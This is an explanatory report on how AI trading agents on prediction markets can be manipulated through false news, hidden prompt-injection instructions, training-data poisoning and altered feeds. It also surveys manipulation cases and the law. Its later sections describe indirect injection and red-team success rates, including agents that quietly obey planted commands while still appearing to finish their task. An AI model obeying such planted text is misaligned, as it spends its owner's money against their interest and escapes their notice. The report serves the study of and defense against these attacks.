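# Poisoning the news and data sources that AI trading agents read

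## How AI agents turn news into trades on prediction markets

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts on future events, such as an election, an interest-rate decision or a football match. Some of the traders are now AI trading agents, which are programs built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. These agents gather information, make forecasts and place orders with little or no human approval. Much of their information comes from news sites, web pages, social posts and data feeds, many of which accept material from almost anyone. Someone who wants to move a price can therefore try to do so by publishing false information where the agents will find it. Stock markets have the same problem, but it is clearest in prediction markets, where a forecast translates directly into a price.

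### What a contract is worth

A hypothetical contract pays its holder $1 if a regulator approves a new industrial plant by 30 June, and nothing otherwise. The contract's rules name a settlement source, which is the document, dataset or authority that decides which side gets the money. Here it would be the regulator's published decisions. Until the contract settles, anyone can buy or sell it at a price between $0 and $1.

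Suppose the contract trades at 30 cents. A trader who puts the chance of approval at 40% has a reason to buy, because each 30 cents spent returns 40 cents on average. A trader who puts it at 20% has a reason to sell, or to buy the opposite contract, which costs about 70 cents and pays $1 if no approval comes. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances, which is why traders read 30 cents as a 30% chance. *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026), a report by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective (ACDC), gives the same reading but qualifies it with "theoretically". That qualifier is fair because fees, the cost of leaving money idle until June and a shortage of willing traders can all keep a price away from what people believe.

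A buyer with forecast *p* who pays price *c* expects a profit of *p* − *c* per contract, before fees. That estimate depends on the forecast being accurate. If the true chance of approval is 25%, a trader who forecast 40% and paid 30 cents loses an average of 5 cents per contract, even if the reasoning looked sound.

Beating a prediction market's price is hard. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) scored a popular market's prices on 1,610 questions about politics, economics and technology. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The market prices scored 0.111, while the AIA Forecaster, an AI system the team built at the investment firm Bridgewater, scored 0.126.

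Fresh news gives traders one of their better chances to profit, because prices take a short while to reflect it. Alur and colleagues give the example of a contract on whether the AI model Grok 4 would come out before the end of 2025. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the implied odds jumped to between 95% and 99%. Traders who bought before the jump profited whether or not they had checked the announcement. This reward for haste is part of what makes false news useful to a manipulator.

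The two main platforms are Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain, and Kalshi. ACDC counted 435,672 Polymarket markets that settled between January 2021 and mid-March 2026, with $54.4 billion wagered on them. Combined trading on the two platforms doubled between May and July 2026, and sports accounted for most of the increase (Radde, 2026, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*).

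Some proposals would use prediction market prices to guide decisions. A company deciding whether to replace its chief executive could open two markets on its future share price, one that counts only if the board dismisses the executive and one that counts only if it doesn't. The board would compare the two prices before voting, and the exchange would then refund all trades in the market whose condition was not met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a form of government that works similarly, which he calls futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and a policy would become law when market prices indicated that it would raise that measure. In either case, a false report that moved prices could also change the decision, which would harm people who had never traded.

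### From the question to the order

A typical forecasting program follows fixed steps. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built theirs on a design they consider representative of systems in use. Their program first gives the model the question, its background and the rules for settling it. The model then writes five search queries. For the plant contract, these might cover the regulator's calendar, the company's application and local objections.

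In the next step, retrieval, the agent searches for documents and gives the model the chosen passages. The search software converts the queries and every article in the archive into lists of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists, and returns the closest matches. Lu and Zhang drew the top 20 from an archive of 17.4 million news articles. The model then rated each article's relevance from 1 to 6, kept at most ten that scored 4 or more, and condensed them into bullet points. Many commercial systems add a keyword search, merge the two rankings and have a second model reorder the result. All of these steps sort articles by subject, so a false article about the right plant and the right regulator still counts as an excellent match.

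The model then reads the summary, writes out its reasoning and outputs a probability. Because language models generate text partly at random, the probability can vary between runs, so Lu and Zhang ran each forecast five times and took the median.

An agent could hardly stay safe by skipping the news altogether, because a model learns nothing after its training data ends and most contracts depend on later events. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on live prediction markets, with market prices hidden from it. On the 64 contracts that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better). The score without search is much worse than answering 50% every time would have earned. The sample is small, but the gap between the two scores is very large.

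An agent compares its forecast with the market price, because it has a reason to trade only when the two differ. The comparison can also change the forecast. Cassi, a company that builds forecasting systems, has a language model review any forecast that is far from the market price and adjust it if necessary. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that this step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. Alur and colleagues found that the most accurate blend on their 1,610 market questions gave about one third of the weight to the AI forecast and two thirds to the price. It scored 0.106, better than either alone. With those weights, an agent that forecasts 80% for a contract priced at 50 cents should act as if the chance were 60%.

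The last step is to decide the size of the order. The published forecasting systems only produce a probability and leave this decision to whoever trades on it. A textbook rule is the Kelly criterion, which maximizes the long-run growth of a trader's capital. When the forecast *p* exceeds the price *c*, the trader spends a fraction (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*) of their capital on the contract. At a price of 50 cents, a forecast of 60% calls for a fifth of the trader's capital, and a forecast of 80% calls for three fifths. Many traders stake less than this because the formula assumes the forecast is correct. Under any such rule, a corrupted forecast still affects both the size and the direction of the trade.

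Stock-trading agents often combine the last three steps. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, describe an agent that receives a day's prices, technical indicators and news text and returns an action (buy, sell or hold), a number of shares, and two price levels at which to close the position. The agent is 130 lines of code around a single call to a small, cheap model. They justify the simple design by its speed, arguing that the advantage from the news is gone by the time a system has deliberated for minutes.

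### One search or many

The cheapest designs search once, read a few passages and answer, while the strongest forecasters search far more. In the AIA Forecaster, ten agents work on the same question independently. Each chooses what to search for, reads the results, picks its next query based on them, and eventually gives a probability. A supervising agent then reads the reasoning of all ten, looks for disagreements and runs more searches to resolve them. If the supervisor reports high confidence in its revised forecast, the system uses that forecast; otherwise it uses the average of the ten.

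Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, for example by forecasting 60% when the evidence supports 85%, so the system then moves each forecast away from 50% by raising its odds to the power √3. A forecast of 60% becomes about 67%, and 80% becomes about 92%. This correction helps on average, but it makes a forecast worse if the original was on the wrong side of 50%, because it moves that forecast further in the wrong direction.

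On a set of 498 questions, a single run scored 0.118, the plain average of ten runs 0.114 and the full system 0.108. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.111, which is too close to the full system's score for the difference to be meaningful. Averaging accounts for much of the improvement over a single run. When the team had a model read the ten forecasts and give its own without further searching, the result was worse than the plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. The supervisor that can search avoids this problem, but it relies on disagreement among the agents to decide what to look up. If all ten agents pick up the same error from one article, the supervisor has much less to guide its search.

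The forecasting system from xAI, the developer of Grok, is simpler and has no supervisor. Bastani and colleagues describe it based on xAI's own account. The model receives the question and can search the web, run code and search the social network X, where anyone with an account can post. It produces eight forecasts, and the system averages them.

In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) rebuilt both systems from their published descriptions. Stadie is also a co-author of the AIA report. They found that the wide search that makes the systems accurate also makes them much more likely to pick up a planted article than a system that runs a single search. Their accuracy is still the reason to expect more such systems. In July 2026, the team behind ForecastBench, a public test that compares AI forecasters with human ones, reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind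 were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction platforms. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation.

### Agents in use in 2026

Brokerages began to allow AI agents this year. Robinhood lets customers connect agents from outside companies to their accounts, and Interactive Brokers and Public have followed, according to Wang and Saxena. On 23 September Public extended the service to prediction markets, where customers' agents can trade Kalshi contracts directly or use the prices as a signal for the rest of a portfolio (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). The crypto exchange Coinbase already had a tool for agents and in November added trading limits that clients can set (Bulusu, 2026, *Coinbase rolls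 out server-enforced guardrails for agentic trading*). These reports do not show how many customers use the services.

The largest direct record of such agents handling real money comes from crypto trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 user-funded accounts, each controlled by a language model, that traded 12 tokens for 21 days in February and March. It shows that thousands of people will let these programs trade their money. Nobody has published an equivalent for Polymarket or Kalshi.

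Bots' share of trading on Polymarket has been measured, but this is not the same as the share held by AI agents. In *Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains* (Bloomberg, April 2026), Silverman, Popper and Patino analyzed every wallet active since the start of 2025. They counted a wallet as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades on the days it was active, or made 1,000 in all. These wallets were 5% of the total and produced 75% of the trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's summary of the analysis, *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

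The definition behind the 75% figure uses only trade counts, so the figure does not measure the share of AI trading agents. It counts a conventional program that quotes prices all day as a bot, but classifies an AI agent that reads the news and trades twice a week as a person. The bots' profits also do not seem to come from good forecasting. Joshua Della Vedova, the finance professor who devised the definition, found that automated traders picked the winning side about half the time and still earned $133 million, while ordinary traders were right 51.3% of the time and lost money. The abstract, which appears in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, attributes the difference to execution, because the bots traded earlier and at better prices. *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots* (Jeff, 2026), an analysis from the investment firm IOSG Ventures, also concludes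 that bots dominate the profits and that AI has not yet taken over.

AI agents can trade on prediction markets, and some certainly do, but their share of the trading is unknown. Noda (2026) claims in *The Great Prediction War*, a post on a software vendor's blog, that AI agents make more than 30% of all trades on prediction markets, but gives no source. Zhang and Stadie call multi-agent forecasting systems "widely deployed on prediction markets", but give no count. Kalshi does not release the kind of user data that Polymarket does, as Pew Research Center notes, so even the share of trading done by bots can't be measured there.

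### A false report about the plant

In the plant example, the contract trades at 30 cents. Someone publishes an article on a site that news search engines collect, falsely reporting that the regulator has agreed to the approval and will announce it shortly. The article reads like ordinary trade news and contains no hidden commands or text addressed to a program. This is a false-evidence attack, in which someone publishes a false report that contains no instructions so that an agent will retrieve it and weigh it as evidence.

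The publisher hasn't altered the settlement source, so on 30 June the contract will pay what it would have paid without the article. But the publisher, who bought at 30 cents, can profit by selling in the weeks before then. This works if agents find the article, raise their forecasts because of it and buy enough to lift the price, and if other traders don't push the price back down before the publisher sells.

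## What counts as manipulating a market with false information

The false article about the plant works only by changing what other traders, human or AI, believe. Other ways to manipulate a market differ in who can stop them and which laws they break.

### Information, trading and action

In *Stock Price Manipulation* (1992), the economists Allen and Gale divided manipulation into three kinds. Information-based manipulation means releasing false information or spreading false rumors. Trade-based manipulation uses only buying and selling. Action-based manipulation uses actions other than trading to change an asset's actual or perceived value. In their example of this third kind, from about 1900, managers of the American Steel and Wire Company sold its shares short, betting that the price would fall, and then closed its mills. The shares dropped from about $60 to about $40. The managers took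 their profit and reopened the mills, and the price recovered.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made it illegal for managers to sell their own firm's shares short and for anyone to release false information about a firm. Allen and Gale showed that a manipulator can still profit from trading alone if other investors think the buyer may know something. The manipulator's buying pushes the price up and their selling pushes it back down, so they would tend to buy high and sell low. But when other investors suspect the buyer is informed, they hold their shares or buy more, and the price stays up long enough for the manipulator to sell.

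A large order can mislead people much as a false report does, but it can also be sincere. The legal scholar Yadlin, in *Is Stock Manipulation Bad*, treats manipulation as communication between the manipulator and the market, and argues that it often reflects knowledge or a genuine belief that the price is wrong. Similarly, investors who bet against a company and then publish a critical report about it want the price to fall, but the report may still be accurate.

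Prediction markets are unusually open to action-based manipulation because many contracts depend on what one person does. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, reports that the platforms caught traders this year including former Congressman George Santos, who had bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address.

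The plant scheme includes trades, but they only collect the profit. The false article is what moves the price, so the scheme is information-based.

### Changing beliefs or changing who gets paid

Unlike a share, a prediction-market contract has a settlement source that someone can tamper with. In the plant example, a manipulator who buys at 30 cents and sells after the article lifts the price to 45 cents gains 15 cents per contract. Someone who could falsify the regulator's published decision would collect the full dollar and make 70 cents, even if every other trader knew that no approval had come.

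An AI trading agent that correctly forecasts a refusal still loses its stake if the market settles on a falsified record showing an approval. Checking the news more carefully can help against a false article, but it doesn't prevent this loss. Only the exchange can choose a settlement source that is hard to corrupt.

One suspected case of tampering involves a weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport, near Paris, whose readings settled Polymarket's contracts on the city's daily high temperature. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the high for the day. On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C, then rose to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity dropped sharply.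 One trader made more than $21,000 by betting that the day's high would not be 18°C. The contracts for the two days attracted about $1.4 million, and each drew more than double the usual volume.

The French forecasting office, Météo-France, inspected the station and then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. Police opened an investigation, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026), but declined to answer questions about the complaint. The readings and the bets are suspicious together, but they don't show who was responsible. On 19 April Polymarket began settling its Paris contracts with data from another airport, Le Bourget, but the contracts still depended on readings from a single site. Pilots and air traffic controllers also use these readings, so the harm from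 tampering could extend well beyond the bettors.

Traders can also target the people who report the news. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the *Times of Israel*, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near the city of Beit Shemesh. Traders had bet more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the contract's rules an intercepted missile did not count. Fabian (2026) recounts in *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* that strangers began asking him to change his report to say the missile had been intercepted. One bettor offered another journalist a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to do it. A man calling himself Haim then sent threats, claimed that Fabian was about to cost him and others $900,000, and mentioned details about Fabian's neighborhood and family. The *Washington Post* reviewed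 one of the messages for its own story, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* ran as *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). Fabian left his report as it was and went to the police. Polymarket said it had banned the accounts involved and would pass their details to the authorities.

During the same campaign, someone circulated a forged screenshot of an email in which Fabian appeared to promise a correction. Anyone who believed it had a reason to buy the "No" side immediately, regardless of how the contract eventually paid out. The pressure on Fabian was meant to change who got paid, while the forged email could also change what traders believed.

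### False reports that moved prices

On 23 April 2013, hackers calling themselves the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within three minutes, the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, lost an estimated $136 billion in value, according to the studies that Wang and Saxena cite. The index recovered within minutes, once the Associated Press and the White House denied the report.

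On 14 May 2015 a takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon appeared in EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) public database of company filings. A firm called PTG Capital Partners, a name similar to that of the well-known investment firm TPG, offered $18.75 a share, nearly three times the market price. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20% before the company said it had received no such offer. Three weeks later the SEC charged a man in Bulgaria with fraud. EDGAR is an official source, but the SEC did not check whether the offer was real before publishing it.

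On the morning of 13 September 2021, the press-release service GlobeNewswire distributed a false announcement under Walmart's name, saying that the company would accept the cryptocurrency Litecoin. News agencies and the Litecoin Foundation's own Twitter account repeated the claim. Litecoin rose by about 30% and gave up the gain within the hour, after Walmart denied the story. A reader who saw the claim in several places might have taken them for separate confirmations, but they all came from the one release.

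The largest move of the four followed a headline on 7 April 2025, when share prices were falling over President Trump's new tariffs. Shortly after 10 a.m. in New York, accounts on X posted that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had said Trump was considering a 90-day pause for every country except China. The television channel CNBC put the claim on screen, and Reuters reported it. The S&P 500, which had been down more than 4% that morning, climbed to a gain of more than 3%. It fell again when the White House called the report false. The headline seems to have come from a misunderstanding of a television interview in which Hassett had avoided the question. Two days later, Trump announced a 90-day pause that excluded China.

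In these four cases, the false claim gained credibility from a channel that traders already watched, and someone with the authority to deny it did so quickly. A manipulator hoping to profit had minutes to sell, or an hour at most. Wang and Saxena study a weaker attacker, who has only a public account and no access to a trusted outlet. They argue that this attacker should be taken seriously because an AI trading agent may act on a post before any person has looked at it.

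### The fake poll of August 2026

A false poll tested prediction markets more directly. In August 2026 an unknown organization called Median Strategies published invented polls on the Los Angeles mayoral race, the Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin and the race for governor of Nevada. The Los Angeles poll gave the mayor, Karen Bass, a lead of about 12 points over Nithya Raman. Bass's campaign shared it as evidence of momentum, and the *California Post* reported it. Several days later, on 17 August, Median admitted to the *Los Angeles Times* that the results were fake.

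*The New York Times* and the poll-tracking site FiftyPlusOne did check, asking Median who ran the firm and how it had done the survey. They got no reply and left the polls out of their databases. Mary Radcliffe, FiftyPlusOne's head of research, admitted that plausible answers might have persuaded her, according to Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet (2026), in *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted*.

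Rahil Prakash, a 21-year-old recent graduate, was behind Median. He told *The Guardian*, as quoted in Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*, that he wanted to find out whether fake polls could get into the news so easily. He also said that nobody had placed bets on the races. Two people with knowledge of his Kalshi account told NPR that the company had found no trades by him on those races, and a Polymarket employee said he did not appear to have an account there. The Polymarket statement is weaker evidence because the company's overseas platform lets people trade anonymously.

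Peoples and colleagues found no discernible price change in the Wisconsin and Nevada markets, but on Kalshi the contract on a Bass victory rose from about 63 to about 65 cents within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favor within minutes, in a market where the typical trade that week had been under $10. The reporters did not establish who controlled those accounts, so it is unknown whether AI agents controlled any of them. Kalshi's spokesman said the markets "barely reacted at all" and presented this as proof that they filter out misinformation.

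The American Prospect, a US political magazine, followed the Polymarket price for longer. The price was 61 cents the day before the poll came out and peaked at 70 cents early on 17 August, just before the exposure. Someone who bought at 61 and sold at 70 would have made about 15% in a few days. But other campaign news reached traders in that time, and the magazine could not find a large purchase followed by a sale. The two-cent jump is better evidence of the poll's effect because it came soon after the poll, but it is too small to justify much alarm. A single thinly traded market doesn't support Kalshi's general claim either.

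### Hard cases

These incidents suggest a working definition. Someone manipulates a market with false information if they try to move a price by publishing a claim that they know is false or misleading, or by publishing one without caring whether it is true.

An honest mistake does not meet the definition of manipulation, however much it moves prices. If the tariff headline began as a misunderstanding, the people who first posted it did not manipulate the market. The headline would still have corrupted the forecast of an AI trading agent that read it, so experiments on how agents respond to false articles also apply to false articles published by mistake.

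Satire is deliberately false, but its author expects readers to recognize it, which AI programs don't always do. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries advised people to eat a small rock every day, repeating a joke from the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. A satirist who only finds out afterwards that trading agents took a joke for news isn't manipulating the market, but one who buys contracts beforehand because agents are likely to misread the joke meets the definition, since the joke is then a means to move the price. A filter that looks only at the text couldn't distinguish these cases, because the text could be identical.

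A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. Suppose an article about the plant accurately states that the company has filed every required document but omits that the regulator's staff have recommended refusal. Readers would overestimate the chance of approval. This counts as manipulation if the author knows about the recommendation and omits it to move the price. It is much harder to prove than an invented approval, because every article leaves something out and the author can say the omission was an editorial choice.

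Profiting from a report one disbelieves is different from publishing it. NPR (2026) interviewed a campaign worker who had learned of an unreleased outside poll showing their candidate well ahead. The poll didn't match the campaign's own numbers, and the worker doubted it. The worker and others bought anyway because they expected the poll to move the market, and they made money when it did. They did not write or publish the poll, so they did not manipulate the market with it, though trading on inside knowledge raises its own legal problems. The case also shows that a price can rise on a report that some buyers think is wrong, as long as they expect others to believe it.

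The last case is a publisher who never trades. A person might push up a candidate's odds for amusement, or for political reasons, because news organizations now report those odds. The definition still applies, because the person intends to move a price. If Prakash's account is accurate, the definition does not cover him, because his target was the news media and the market movement was a side effect. US law draws the line in a slightly different place.

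### What the law requires

The main US law for prediction markets is the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces. Congress defined "commodity" broadly enough to include events that have economic consequences and are outside the control of the contract's parties. Section 6(c)(1) bans any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance" in connection with contracts the Act covers. The CFTC applies that ban through Rule 180.1, which it adopted in *Prohibition on the Employment, or Attempted Employment, of Manipulative and Deceptive Devices* (2011). The rule prohibits schemes to defraud, untrue statements of important facts, omissions that make a statement misleading, and false reports about market information.

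Rule 180.1 requires less than the working definition. The CFTC does not have to show that the accused intended to create an artificial price or did so. Attempted deception is enough, and Congress left out the purchase-or-sale requirement found in the equivalent law for shares. A hoaxer who never traded could therefore break the rule. The CFTC would still have to show that the deception was connected with a covered contract, which would be difficult if the hoaxer meant only to fool newspapers. NPR asked the CFTC and the Department of Justice about the Median polls, and neither replied.

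The accused must have acted intentionally or recklessly, not just carelessly. Rule 180.1 also exempts people who pass inaccurate information to a price-reporting service in good faith. The degree of recklessness that should be required is disputed. The law firm Clifford Chance argues that the rule's wording makes it easy to misapply, because Congress borrowed the language of section 6(c)(1) from securities law and gave no sign of wanting a different standard of intent.

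Section 9(a)(2) of the Act makes it a crime to "knowingly" deliver false or misleading reports about market information or conditions that tend to affect a commodity's price, or to manipulate or attempt to manipulate the price itself. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. For a completed price manipulation, courts have traditionally required proof that the accused could influence the price, intended to do so, and caused an artificial price. Proving that someone caused an artificial price is difficult for an event contract, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without the false report.

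In the European Union, Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation covers anyone who spreads information, including rumors, that gives or is likely to give false or misleading signals about a financial instrument. It applies if the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false. "Ought to have known" is a lower standard than recklessness, so a careless publisher is more likely to be liable in the EU than in the United States. When the publisher is a journalist, authorities must take press freedom into account, unless the journalist profits or means to mislead the market. Article 12 also bans people who already hold an instrument from voicing an opinion about it in the media and then profiting from the effect, unless they disclose the conflict of interest.

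| Provision | What must be false or misleading | State of mind | Effect on the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 (US) | A statement, omission, report or scheme | Intent or recklessness | None required |
| Section 9(a)(2), false reports (US) | A report on market information or conditions | Knowledge | The information must tend to affect a price |
| Section 9(a)(2), price manipulation (US) | Nothing | Intent to move the price | An artificial price, unless the charge is an attempt |
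| Article 12, spreading information (EU) | Information that sends a false or misleading signal | Knew or ought to have known | A likely false signal is enough |

The EU regulation protects share prices more securely than event contracts, because it covers financial instruments on European trading venues, while gambling regulators in France, Belgium and Romania have treated Polymarket as unlicensed betting. Tampering with a settlement source may also break laws unrelated to markets. The complaint over the Paris weather station concerned interference with a data system, and the threats to Fabian would be a police matter even if nobody had placed a bet.

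The false article about the plant would be a strong case under Rule 180.1 if the contract traded on a US exchange, because its author invented the approval and bought contracts beforehand. The CFTC would not need to measure the price move. Finding the author would be harder. The law originally set the maximum civil penalty for manipulation at $1 million or three times the gain, whichever was greater. That is a serious threat to a named person, but much less of one to somebody with an anonymous website and a cryptocurrency wallet.

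### New rules for prediction markets

Regulators spent much of 2026 considering which contracts exchanges may offer. In March the CFTC asked for public comment on prediction markets and pointed to the need for protection against manipulation, according to Insurance Journal's *US Commodity Regulator Kicks Off Rulemaking for Prediction Markets* (2026). Unchained's *CFTC Proposes Its First Formal Prediction Markets Rule to Vet Event Contracts* reports that the agency also urged exchanges to consult it before listing contracts vulnerable to manipulation, such as bets on a particular athlete's injuries. The same reasoning would apply to a contract settled by a single thermometer's reading.

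On 10 June the CFTC formally proposed a rule specifying which contracts it may prohibit as contrary to the public interest. Mayer Brown's *The Odds Are In* (2026) gives 27 July as the deadline for comments. The agency would judge each contract individually, with a 90-day review. The proposal would leave Rule 180.1 unchanged, so it would not change what counts as a deceptive report. The CFTC has said that further rules may follow, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Consults on Proposed Rules for Event Contracts*. In May, Minnesota became the first state to ban prediction markets, according to an NPR headline in KVCR's *Tagged* listing.

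Platforms also set their own rules, and one of Kalshi's covers false information from people it pays. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June, some posts on X that spread misinformation about the result carried "paid partnership" labels, and Kalshi and Polymarket took action. Kalshi has since told its paid partners not to question the accuracy of official results, and says it will end partnerships with any who allege rigging without evidence. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) published these details from a memo. The rule applies only to Kalshi's partners and only to elections, so it would not cover an outsider who published a false article about a plant.

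### When the deceived party is a program

Most of this law assumes that a person reads the false report. That assumption causes few problems when an article plainly but falsely states that a regulator has approved a plant, because the claim would deceive a human reader too. Section 6(c)(1)'s ban on false reports covers delivery "by any means of communication whatsoever" and doesn't specify who must read them, so an author would be unlikely to escape liability because only AI agents had visited the page. Wang and Saxena note that regulators already treat manipulation through social media as covered by existing rules.

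The law is less clear when a text deceives programs but not people. Wang and Saxena describe an experiment by Rizvani and colleagues, who replaced letters in headlines with lookalike characters and added clauses that human readers could not see. One day of such headlines lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Under fraud law, a false statement normally has to be one that a reasonable investor would have considered important. It is not obvious how to apply that test to a clause that no investor could see. A hidden command to the model may not even state anything that could be true or false, though a prosecutor could still call the whole arrangement a deceptive scheme.

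Older cases about automated systems reached different results. In *SEC v. Dorozhko* (2009), a US appeals court considered a hacker who had stolen a company's earnings figures and traded on them. It held that lying about one's identity to get into a computer is deceptive, but doubted that merely exploiting a weakness in the code is. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), another appeals court upheld the fraud conviction of a trader who had placed large orders that he planned to cancel. His victims included high-frequency trading firms, which rely on automated systems. In 2012, Norway's supreme court acquitted two small investors who had worked out how a broker's pricing program responded to small trades and had profited from the pattern.

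In the case of Avraham Eisenberg, a New York judge took a narrow view of what it means to deceive software. In 2022 Eisenberg drove up the price of a token on the crypto platform Mango Markets and borrowed about $110 million against his inflated holdings. A jury convicted him, but in May 2025 the judge acquitted him of wire fraud, finding that he had not lied to the platform, which lent automatically to anyone with enough collateral. The judge threw out the other convictions because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong place.

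None of these cases involved a language model that traded on a false report, so it is legally unsettled whether deceiving software counts as fraud. The decisions suggest that a false-evidence attack may count, because a false claim in ordinary words looks like a lie whether a person or a program reads it. Text that works only because of a quirk in how a model reads may not count, because using it looks more like exploiting a weakness in code, which the court in *Dorozhko* hesitated to call deception.

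## Hidden instructions, corrupted training data and altered data feeds

Besides publishing a false report, the buyer could mislead the agents that trade the plant contract by hiding a command for them to obey, corrupting a model before anyone uses it, or altering the prices and records that an agent relies on. These methods require different access and timing, so they suit different attackers.

| Attack | What the attacker corrupts | When the attacker acts | Access the attacker needs |
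|---|---|---|---|
| False-evidence attack | The evidence that the model weighs | Before the agent searches | A site or account that the agent's search covers |
| Hidden-instruction attack | The task that the model carries out | Before the agent searches | The same, or a way to insert text into someone else's page |
| Training-data poisoning | The model itself | Before the developer trains it, often months before the trade | Pages or files that the developer collects |
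| Altered data feed | Prices, tool responses or the agent's own records | While the agent is in use | Control of a data provider, a connection or the agent's stored files |

In a false-evidence attack, the agent still reads and weighs the news as its owner asked. A hidden-instruction attack, also called prompt injection, places text in a document that a model may obey as a command. For example, an accurate article about the plant could contain a hidden instruction for any program reading it to forecast approval. Checking the article's facts would not reveal the attack.

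### Commands and data in one stream

A language model receives the developer's rules, the owner's question and the articles from the search as a single sequence of text. Software marks where each part begins, but the model has only learned from examples to treat the parts differently, and that learning can fail. Database software avoids a similar problem by accepting a command separately from the data it applies to, so a customer name that looks like a command does no damage. A language model has no separate channel for commands, and it has to understand the sentences in an article to use them, including any that are phrased as requests.

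Perez and Ribeiro described the early form of the attack in *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022), in which a user types a command that overrides an application's instructions. In *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), Greshake and colleagues showed that someone with no access to the conversation could do the same by placing commands in a web page or email that the model later retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Indirect injection is the version that matters for trading, because an outsider who can't type into someone else's agent can still publish a page that it reads.

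Anthropic, the developer of Claude, says that web-browsing agents are especially exposed to hidden instructions because any page, advertisement or embedded document may contain them, and because an attacker could exploit the many actions the agents can take. A trading agent that searches widely reads many such pages and can spend its owner's money.

### How often hidden instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition run by the security firm Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave the model an ordinary task, such as checking email, and let the participant write one part of what it would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Success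 rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. An attacker on the open web would know much less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound. But the rates count every attempt, including early experiments, so they could understate the success of a patient attacker who experimented in private and published only what worked.

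Those models date from 2025, and newer ones resist better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for 1,810 attacks from this year's rounds of the Gray Swan competition. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. On a Gray Swan test, Anthropic's Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts and Fable 5 had 2.8%, according to The Decoder. The two companies may not have used the same attacks, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

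Tests on web browsing are closest to what a news-reading agent does, and their results vary widely. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites figures showing that attacks succeeded in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29% against Sonnet 4.6. VentureBeat reports a rate of 31% for the later Opus 4.8 in a browser before safeguards. That rise may reflect a harder test more than a weaker model, because Anthropic had professional attackers work on 129 web environments that it had kept out of training. The Decoder reports that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios.

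Many trading agents will use cheaper and faster models than these. *INFUSE* (2026) tested newer and older models, including small ones, and found that hidden instructions compromised an average of 19.6% of attacked runs when a model judged the results, or 15.4% under a fixed check. GPT-5 often treated the planted commands as a legitimate part of its job. It still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so an owner who looked only at the finished work might notice nothing wrong.

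Someone trying to move a price needs enough agents to obey to produce a large volume of orders, whereas a thief needs only one. Averaging forecasts also weakens an attack that works on only a few agents. If all ten agents in the AIA Forecaster started at 30% and one was hijacked into forecasting 100%, the average would rise only to 37%, and the disagreement would give the supervisor a reason to search again. This protection disappears if the same command works on all ten, which is a real possibility when they run on the same model and read the same page.

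### Defenses against hidden instructions

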